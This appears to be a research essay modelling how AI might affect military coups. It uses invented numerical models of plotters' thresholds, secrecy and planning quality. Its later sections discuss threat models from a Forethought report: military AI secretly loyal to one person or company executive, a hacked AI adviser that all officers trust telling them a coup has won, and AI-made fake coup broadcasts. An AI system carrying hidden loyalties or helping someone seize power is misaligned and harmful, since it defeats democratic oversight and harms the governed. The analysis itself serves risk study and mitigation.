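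The differences between countries are harder to dismiss. In Zhu Qi's figures, nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. If each attempt had an even chance of success, 13 in a row would fail only about once in 8,000 times. Venezuelan plotters either accepted very poor odds or repeatedly misjudged them. A world average near one half therefore does not show that plotters everywhere use the same threshold for acting.

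Some of the best evidence for selection comes from civil wars. Bell and Sudduth (2017), in *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War*, found that war makes coup attempts more likely but makes each attempt significantly less likely to succeed. A lower threshold for attempting a coup would have both effects, because weaker plots would go ahead. Officers who fear a rebel victory have less to lose from a failed coup, since doing nothing may also ruin them. Bell and Sudduth found that the risk of a coup was much higher when the rebels were strong, which fits this explanation. But war could also reduce the success rate directly, for example if the government has more loyal troops under arms.

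Rulers can lower the threshold themselves by making it worse for an officer to do nothing. Zhu Qi gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command. Suppose an officer would gain 6 if a coup succeeded and lose 6 if it failed, so that his threshold is 50 per cent when doing nothing is safe. If he now expects to lose 2 by doing nothing, success is 8 better than inaction and failure only 4 worse, and his threshold falls to 33 per cent. An officer whom the ruler might punish even if he stays loyal gives up less safety by rebelling, which may partly explain Capozza's conclusion that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them.

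Other findings suggest that plotters do not fully adjust to their chances of success. De Bruin found that rival armed forces made coups less likely to succeed but no less frequent. If plotters had recognised the danger and launched only when the odds were good enough, the number of attempts should have fallen rather than the success rate. Gassebner and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Bell, which found that democracy affects whether coups succeed more than whether they occur.

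Baker and colleagues, unlike Capozza, assume that an attempt occurs whenever a successful coup would benefit the participants, however strong the regime is. When they simulated weaker regimes, the number of country-years with an attempt stayed at 398, while the number with a successful coup rose from 173 to about 200. The unchanged number of attempts follows from their assumption and is not evidence for it. If easier planning worked like a weakening of the regime, their model would predict more successes from the same number of attempts, whereas Capozza's would predict more attempts with the same success rate.

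### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented, but they show how planning could affect both frequency and success. Suppose a coup's chance of success is

a × t,

where a is the quality of execution, which good planning improves, and t is the chance that enough officers come over or stand aside. Across all plots, t varies evenly from 0 to 1. Plotters know both numbers and launch if their chance of success is above 0.5.

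With a = 0.7, t must exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, so plotters launch 29 per cent of plots. These plots have a 50 to 70 per cent chance of success, and on average 60 per cent succeed. If better planning raises a to 0.9, t must exceed only 0.56. Plotters then launch 44 per cent of plots, and 70 per cent of those succeed.

For every hundred plots, the number of successful coups rises from 17 to 31. About five of the 14 extra successes come from plots that would have gone ahead anyway, and about nine from plots that would not have. The success rate rises by ten percentage points, but a researcher who looked only at that rate would miss most of the change.

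The table shows how the results change under other assumptions. Each row alters one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Plots launched per 100, a = 0.7 | Plots launched per 100, a = 0.9 | Success rate, a = 0.7 | Success rate, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29 | 44 | 60% | 70% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 57 | 67 | 50% | 60% |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 14 | 33 | 65% | 75% |
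| t never exceeds 0.6 | 0 | 7 | none launched | 52% |
| t never exceeds 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none launched | none launched |
| Good execution also wins over officers | 0 | 38 | none launched | 66% |

Planning increases the number of attempts most where plotters are cautious. Attempts more than double with a threshold of 0.6 but rise by only a sixth with one of 0.3. Easier planning might therefore make the most difference where failed plotters face severe punishment, as long as some plots have enough potential allies.

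If t never exceeds 0.5, even flawless execution would give plotters at most a 50% chance of success, so they don't attempt a coup. This could happen in Little's model after a regime has survived an attempt, since officers then expect one another to stay loyal. Where t can reach 0.6, better planning leads to a few attempts where there were none before. These two kinds of country are hard to tell apart in advance, since neither has had any coups.

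In the last row, the chance of winning over officers is a × t instead of t, as it might be if a smooth operation helped convince them that the coup had worked. Planning then counts twice, so its effect is much larger. This is close to the planning side's reply to Singh. Planning could also have little effect if almost the whole army supports the plotters, who may then succeed however badly they execute the coup.

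In this model, better planning can raise a from 0.7 to at most 1, which multiplies a plot's chance of success by 1.43. A plot with a 30 per cent chance of winning over enough officers would go from a 21 per cent chance of success to 30 per cent, which would still be too low for the plotters to launch it. Doubling the chance of winning over enough officers, with a still at 0.7, would raise the chance of success to 42 per cent.

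The model can also reproduce the pattern since the Cold War, in which attempts have fallen steeply while the success rate has stayed fairly steady. If the highest value of t fell from 1 to 0.8 and execution stayed at 0.7, launches would drop from 29 to 11 per hundred plots, but the success rate would fall only from 60 to 53 per cent.

### If plotters move as soon as they can

So far, each plot in the model has involved a single decision, but Capozza's plotters watch the odds change over time. Suppose the chance of winning over officers climbs slowly in each plot to a peak, and these peaks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Plotters launch as soon as a × t reaches 0.5. Better planning still raises launches from 29 to 44 per hundred plots, but every attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success at either level of planning. Successful coups rise from 14 to 22 per hundred plots entirely because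 there are more attempts.

Better-prepared plotters would also move sooner, because the officers' support has to reach only 0.56 instead of 0.71. They could launch a coup with fewer allies and be no more likely to win than before.

This result depends on the odds changing gradually and on plotters noticing. If support for a coup jumps overnight, plotters' chances may rise far above the threshold before they can act. That could help explain why all 22 coups that Koehler and Albrecht identified during mass uprisings succeeded. LSE's *What Predicts a Coup*, which covers 150 countries over four decades, found that rapid political and economic shifts predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. If such shifts often trigger coups, many plotters probably launch with chances above their threshold, and better planning would make coups more successful as well as more frequent.

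### Fewer people who could talk

Planning might also help by reducing the number of people who need to know about a plot. If each of 20 conspirators independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54 per cent.

A plot with 15 conspirators has a 63 per cent chance of surviving until launch. An AI system that did the work of five of them would let about a sixth more plots reach that point, even if the plan were no better.

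Five people is a generous assumption, since most conspirators are there because they command troops or can influence someone who does, and software that writes plans cannot replace them. If each of 20 conspirators has a 3 per cent chance of leaking the plot, removing one whose sole job is planning raises the chance of secrecy from 54 to 56 per cent. If the planner is instead an outsider whom the others hardly know, with a 10 per cent chance of leaking it, removing him raises the chance of secrecy from about 50 to 56 per cent.

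Removing people can also reduce support for the plot. If the five who leave would have brought in friends from other units, and losing those friends reduced the chance of winning over officers by more than 14 per cent, the coup would be less likely to succeed despite the better secrecy. The AI system could also be a source of leaks. If its provider watches for such requests, replacing five conspirators with it improves secrecy only if the chance of the provider exposing the plot is below 14 per cent.

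Leaks are also not really independent of each other. Zhu Qi points out that conspirators have reason to doubt their leaders' promises, because purges often follow a successful coup, while the incumbent can offer safer and more predictable rewards for betraying the plot. If the plotters' prospects worsen, several people may decide to talk at once. A microphone in the right room would also expose the plot whether it had ten members or twenty.

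Better secrecy would appear in the data as more attempts, since an informer usually stops a plot before it becomes an attempt. Reducing the group from 20 to 15, combined with the better execution in the original model, would raise attempts from 16 to 28 per hundred plots and successful coups from 9 to 20. On these assumptions, the better plan accounts for most of that increase.

### Governments would have the same planners

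In all of these calculations, only the plotters improve. A government that used AI to prepare its guards and communications could bring the quality of the plotters' execution back from 0.9 to 0.7, which would leave coups as frequent and as successful as before. If the government lowered it to 0.6, plotters would launch only 17 per cent of plots, and 55 per cent of those would succeed.

Governments could also make secrecy harder. If better surveillance raised each conspirator's chance of exposing the plot from 3 to 4 per cent, a group of 15 would stay secret 54 per cent of the time. That is about the same as for the original group of 20, so the surveillance would cancel the benefit of replacing five people.

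It is unclear which side would gain more. Governments already employ professional planners and may gain little from another, whereas a group of captains may have none. But a government can rehearse its defence openly and ask its own officers for information that plotters would have to collect in secret. Zhu Qi argues that incumbents also understand the factions around them better than plotters do. The plotters' main advantage is that they choose when to start, while a government would have to stay prepared for years.

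Better planning by a ruler could even provoke a coup. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators tend to purge rivals when the rivals are temporarily too weak to overthrow them. An AI system that helped a dictator recognise such moments might lead to more purges. Officers who expected a purge, as Amin did, would have less to lose from a coup and might attempt one at worse odds. Coup attempts would then be more frequent but less likely to succeed, as Bell and Sudduth found during civil wars.

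### Polished plans and honest ones

Plotters act on what they believe about their chances. Suppose an AI-written plan convinces them that the quality of their execution is 0.9 when it is still 0.7. They launch 44 per cent of plots instead of 29 per cent, but the success rate falls from 60 to 54 per cent. The number of failed coups rises by more than three quarters. Successful coups also increase, from 17 to 24 per hundred plots, because some of the plots they overrate still work. If plotters instead launch as soon as they think they have an even chance, their actual success rate is only 39 per cent.

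A plan may look convincing even when its most important assumption is wrong. According to the Justice Department, the American criminal complaint against two participants in the 2014 coup attempt in the Gambia alleged that about ten to twelve conspirators entered the country. Investigators said that the group expected up to 160 Gambian soldiers to join it, according to Inter Press Service. That expectation was mistaken, and Lamin Sanneh's written strategy for the coup could not make up for it. An AI planner that accepted a user's mistaken estimate of his support would produce a better-written plan with the same flaw.

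An honest assessment could prevent some coups. Plotters who believed their execution was at 0.9, then learned it was 0.7, would drop about a third of the plots they had meant to launch. The success rate would rise from 54 to 60 per cent because the dropped plots would be the weakest, but there would be fewer successful coups.

Accurate advice can also encourage plotters. Suppose plotters launch only if they expect at least a 50 per cent chance of success. If they know nothing about their support among officers, they assume the average 50 per cent chance of winning them over. With execution at 0.7, they expect a 35 per cent chance of success and do not launch. If an adviser could tell each group its real chance of winning over officers, the 29 per cent with the best chances would go ahead. Whether accurate advice prevents or causes coups therefore depends on whether plotters are usually too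 confident or too timid. The overall success rate does not show which is more common, since overconfident plotters with the same threshold could easily win half the time.

An honest adviser could say little about the best day to act. According to the LSE study, analysts can measure the conditions that raise the risk of a coup but can't predict exactly when one will happen. An officer who expects to be arrested within days might also ignore poor odds, because waiting would not make him safer.

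### What data could narrow the answer

An increase in attempts would be easier to detect than an increase in their success rate. A rise of 56 per cent, as in the original model, would take the post-Cold War average from 3.7 attempts a year to about 5.8. Even if the old rate were known exactly, it would take about nine years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60 to 70 per cent would require about 350 attempts before the change and 350 after it. At 5.8 attempts a year, the later 350 alone would take about 60 years.

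Savage and Caverley found that military-backed coup attempts were about twice as likely in countries that received American military training. Better planning leads to more attempts in the original model, but so does a higher t, so the training could have worked entirely through friendships and prestige. A more useful comparison would need something that gives officers better plans but no new contacts. AI systems might make this comparison possible if they become available in some countries years before others, although governments that restrict AI may also watch their officers more closely.

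The Cline Center's list of failed conspiracies consists mostly of plots that authorities exposed, so researchers would need fuller records to estimate how many plots never reach an attempt. If AI mainly helped plotters keep secrets, yearly counts of thwarted plots, such as those described in the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015), should fall relative to attempts. The same would happen if governments became worse at finding plots or stopped announcing the ones they found.

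The launch threshold may be easier to study, because court records and biographies often show what happened to plotters who failed. If Capozza is right, countries that punish failure more severely should have fewer attempts and a higher success rate, other things being equal. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar plotters. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, warns that coups by different types of plotters have fundamentally different causes, so combining them can hide how each type works. Even in the same army, a general facing early retirement and a captain hoping for the presidency may have very different thresholds.

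Trial records could also show how many conspirators each plot had and what each contributed. If most were commanders, an AI planner could replace very few. Such records would overrepresent large conspiracies, because those are the most likely to have had an informer.

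## Could AI supply what plotters lack besides a plan?

AI that did the troops' work could replace many more conspirators than an AI planner, which could replace only a few. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar regard this as the greater danger in their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. Even without robots, AI could also change what officers believe during a coup. Both uses of AI would matter even if every plotter already had a good plan.

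### Soldiers who do not refuse

Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that took over this work could be loyal to a single person. That loyalty might be open, as when a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, or it might be secret, most likely to an executive at the company that built the systems.

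In the paper's argument, AI that is superhuman at strategic planning matters mainly if only a few people have it. If everyone had it, the paper argues, different groups could keep one another in check. The paper therefore recommends making AI with strong general planning skills public wherever possible, which treats widely available planning skill as closer to a safeguard than a danger.

The argument assumes much better AI than existed when the report came out in April 2025. The report describes systems that surpass the best human experts and, in its most worrying scenarios, robots and drones that replace all of an army's soldiers. It also reports that many researchers thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI has improved a great deal since then, but armies still consist mostly of people.

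In his AXRP interview, Davidson gave planning an even smaller role. He said a head of state with an army of loyal robots would need no brilliant strategy, because it would be obvious what to do. He was much less sure that a leader could take power with a superb AI planner but no loyal machines. The planner's most obvious use would be to advise on getting loyal machines into the army. Davidson's argument therefore suggests that even with superhuman planners, plotters would find obedience harder to get than plans.

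This fits several of the earlier cases. A system built to obey the president might have cleared the helicopters in Seoul at once, and the Soviet plotters of 1991 would have had less reason to doubt loyal machines than to doubt their troops. Forethought also expects that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, including general strikes like the one that defeated Kapp.

### Why a loyal tenth might be enough

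Davidson told AXRP that he finds Singh's theory "fairly compelling", and he applies it to military AI. A plotter would not need to control every system. If a tenth were secretly loyal to him and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the loyal tenth could seize power unopposed. Most successful coups already depend on soldiers staying in their barracks. A seemingly cautious rule that armed robots do nothing when their commanders disagree about the law would guarantee that inaction.

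The earlier global game shows how much depends on that passivity. Suppose loyal machines make up a share f of the forces, the coup needs a share θ in total, and human officers decide for themselves as before. An officer at the cutoff treats every share of human joiners as equally likely, so he puts the chance of success at (1 − θ) / (1 − f). With the same payoffs, the strongest regime the plotters can overthrow is the one for which

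(1 − θ) / (1 − f) = 7/12.

Without machines, the coup succeeds if it needs no more than 42 per cent of the forces. That limit rises to 47.5 per cent if machines loyal to the plotters make up a tenth of the forces, and to 59 per cent if they make up 30 per cent. A loyal tenth therefore helps only modestly when everyone else is a human officer. It becomes decisive in Davidson's scenario because the other machines do not resist.

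A few machines could still matter a lot in an army where officers watch one another before deciding whether to rebel. In the altered version of Granovetter's example, one commander rebelled alone because all the others were waiting for at least two rebels. A single robot unit under the first rebel's control would count as the second, and all the others would then follow. A false report of a second rebel had the same effect, but an officer who checked on the robot unit could confirm that it existed.

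Machines could also make loyal officers more willing to fight. In Singh's account, officers avoid choosing different sides partly because they do not want to kill soldiers from their own army. They would have fewer qualms about destroying robots. In the earlier game with two commanders, the one who favoured the government joined the coup if he thought his colleague was more than two-thirds likely to join. If the colleague's troops are machines and fighting them scores 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. Coups with robots on one side might therefore resemble battles more than past coups have, which would make operational skill more valuable.

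### Fabricated news of a coup

People can already use AI to spread false reports that a coup has succeeded. On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook, in which journalists appeared to report that an unidentified colonel was taking power in France. He made it with AI, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025). Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) reports more than 12 million views, and Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* reports more than 16 million by the time its creator took it down.

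One of the people the video fooled was an African head of state, who messaged President Emmanuel Macron directly on Facebook to ask what was happening, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Misbar (2025) reports that Macron was amused at first but then had his team ask Facebook's parent company, Meta, to remove the video. Facebook did not block it, and the teenager deleted it himself after the backlash from France.

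No French officer appears to have acted on the video. Officers in Paris could look outside or telephone headquarters. A president thousands of kilometres away had less to go on, but even he checked by messaging Macron, whom the colonel had supposedly overthrown. His message reached Macron five days after the video first appeared, and many coups are over within hours. A fake like this has little chance of working while the leader can still answer messages. It might help plotters more if they had already captured him, so it would support a physical seizure of power, not replace one.

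False reports could also affect how foreign governments respond. Two days before the teenager posted his video, Nigeria's air force helped defeat the coup attempt in Benin. A neighbour that wrongly believed a coup was complete might not send help. But governments with embassies and intelligence services have better sources than social media, and a few hours of confusion would help plotters only if the neighbour had been about to act.

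Much of the false information around real coups does not require AI. Dubawa found that a Facebook video said to show Burkinabe crowds supporting their ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, after a foiled plot in April 2025 came from Cameroon in 2014. After the November 2025 coup in Guinea-Bissau, a claim spread that the new leader would serve for three years, although the military had announced one year. AI makes such material easier to produce and more specific, but plotters already had enough ways to lie without it.

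### When officers stop trusting broadcasts

Easily made fakes may also hurt plotters, because officers who expect fakes will doubt a true announcement. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (June 2025) examined a speech of more than 25 minutes that Traoré had apparently never given. One copy on Facebook had 626,000 likes. Singh thought a general's appearance in person was very convincing, but an appearance on a screen proves much less if people with little skill can fake it.

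Suppose an officer thinks before any broadcast that a coup has a 30 per cent chance of having succeeded. A successful coup always produces an announcement, and an unsuccessful one produces a false announcement with probability q. When he sees an announcement, he should put the chance of success at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

If false announcements are rare, with q at 10 per cent, the broadcast raises his estimate to 81 per cent and he joins. If q is 50 per cent, it raises his estimate to only 46 per cent, below the 58 per cent he needed in the earlier example, so he stays loyal.

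Governments face the same difficulty. President Erdoğan helped to defeat the Turkish coup of 2016 with a video call on television, and plotters today could dismiss such a call as a fake. If neither side's messages convince anyone, officers have to judge by the troops they can see and by what colleagues they trust tell them. This would favour plotters who really control the capital, as Luttwak recommends, over those who are bluffing. It would also make old classmates more useful, since an officer can confirm that he is speaking to a friend by asking something that a stranger with a voice generator would not know.

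### One adviser for the whole army

Officers might still believe a source they consulted every day. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. In this scenario, senior officials hack the adviser and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete, and the army offers no serious resistance.

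This would be more like a national broadcast than a private telephone call. Each officer would receive the message alone, but if he knew that his colleagues used the same adviser, he could expect them to have received it too. It might even be more persuasive than radio, because officers know that rebels seize radio stations, while the adviser would have been right about other things for months.

The scenario requires officers to trust the adviser about their own colleagues, about whom it may have no special knowledge, and not to check with each other what they have been told. If a third of the army used a different system, every officer who heard that the coup had won would soon meet someone whose adviser had not mentioned it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, mainly because of the risk of secret loyalties. This protects an army only if officers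 use different systems, and in Forethought's scenario the army already has several providers but one still dominates because it is better.

This danger does not depend on AI being good at planning. A mediocre AI adviser that everyone trusted would serve the plotters as well as a brilliant one, provided they could control what it said. Very few people could gain that control, so such an adviser would be scarce, unlike written plans.

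### People who can still refuse

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that rulers with AI still depend on other people. AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but a ruler who sees an opponent still has to send someone to stop him, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. For example, even if President Yoon had known exactly where every lawmaker in Seoul was, he would still have needed soldiers willing to drag them out.

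In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) is more worried. She argues that officials who quietly delay, leak or refuse have long protected democracy, and that autocrats could use AI to find and remove them. She and Lian may both be right, since a ruler could identify every reluctant colonel and still lack willing replacements. But years of effective surveillance might leave an army with few officers who dare to hesitate.

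Surveillance also makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian co-wrote, explains that any system that scores people by risk has to trade missed threats against false alarms. Suppose ten of an army's 2,000 officers are plotting. A sensitive system might catch nine of them but also flag 5 per cent of the loyal officers, or about 100 people. A stricter one might flag only 0.5 per cent of the loyal officers, or about ten, but catch only five plotters. If the ruler purges everyone the sensitive system flags, many loyal officers will have less to lose from a coup, as Idi Amin did.

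Lian's argument is about rulers, but it applies even more strongly to plotters who need people to act for them. A ruler can pay enforcers, promote them and punish them under the law, while plotters can offer only promises. Plotters also rarely have a surveillance system to detect who is shirking.

However, plotters also benefit when other people shirk, because a government under attack needs somebody to fight for it. AI surveillance could warn a president that a coup had begun, but the warning would not save him if his guards stayed in their quarters. Unreliable enforcers are therefore a serious problem for a president who is attempting a self-coup or defending himself against a coup, but much less of one for a general who only needs them to do nothing for a night.

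The argument would stop applying if machines replaced the enforcers. But political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that machines would free a ruler from dependence on people. His *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) summarises an article he wrote with security expert Bruce Schneier. They argue that a ruler who automates his officials comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain the system, whose work he cannot judge. These engineers could side with a challenger and let warnings reach the ruler late. Russia seems to recognise its need for such people, since it exempted IT workers from its 2022 mobilisation.

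Forethought expects AI to take over AI development, which would remove most of the engineers as well. Gunitsky thinks AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, although he met a prominent researcher who disagreed. If Gunitsky is right, plotters in an automated state would still need allies inside it, but would seek them among engineers as well as colonels.

### Who would gain the most

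Heads of state would probably gain the most from obedient machines, because they already have a legal claim to command them. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control of the army, but he was not confident that its text would rule out robots that obeyed only the president. Some governments already want to automate their civil services. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

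Senior officers would gain from military AI only if it obeyed them and not the head of state. A general could then act without the cooperation of the colonels and captains below him. If the AI obeyed the head of state instead, the army would be less able to overthrow him, and automation might lead to fewer military coups and more self-coups. To guard against both, Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI for a coup.

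Leaders of AI companies could gain the ability to stage a coup with their own products, which they do not have now. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had done this. He pointed out that manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a company that supplied the AI for all of them would need no partners. The company's leader would still have to hide the systems' loyalty to the leader from the army that tested them. In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent AI system, but they expected it to become easier once AI did the development work.

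The countries with the most advanced AI have had few coups, while most coup-prone countries would have to rent it from abroad and could lose access at short notice. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from the two most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic, and Gunitsky notes that the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler or general who used a rented system during a coup would depend on a foreign company and its government to keep it running.

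Outsiders and junior officers would gain the least. They can make fake broadcasts as easily as anyone else, but the French video suggests that a fake achieves little without troops. Hacking might give them more, but they would need much better AI than the army whose systems they were attacking, and they are unlikely to get it first. Mercenaries like Simon Mann's could use AI to write a better plan and forge a better announcement, but they would still need someone inside the country to give them control of its machines.
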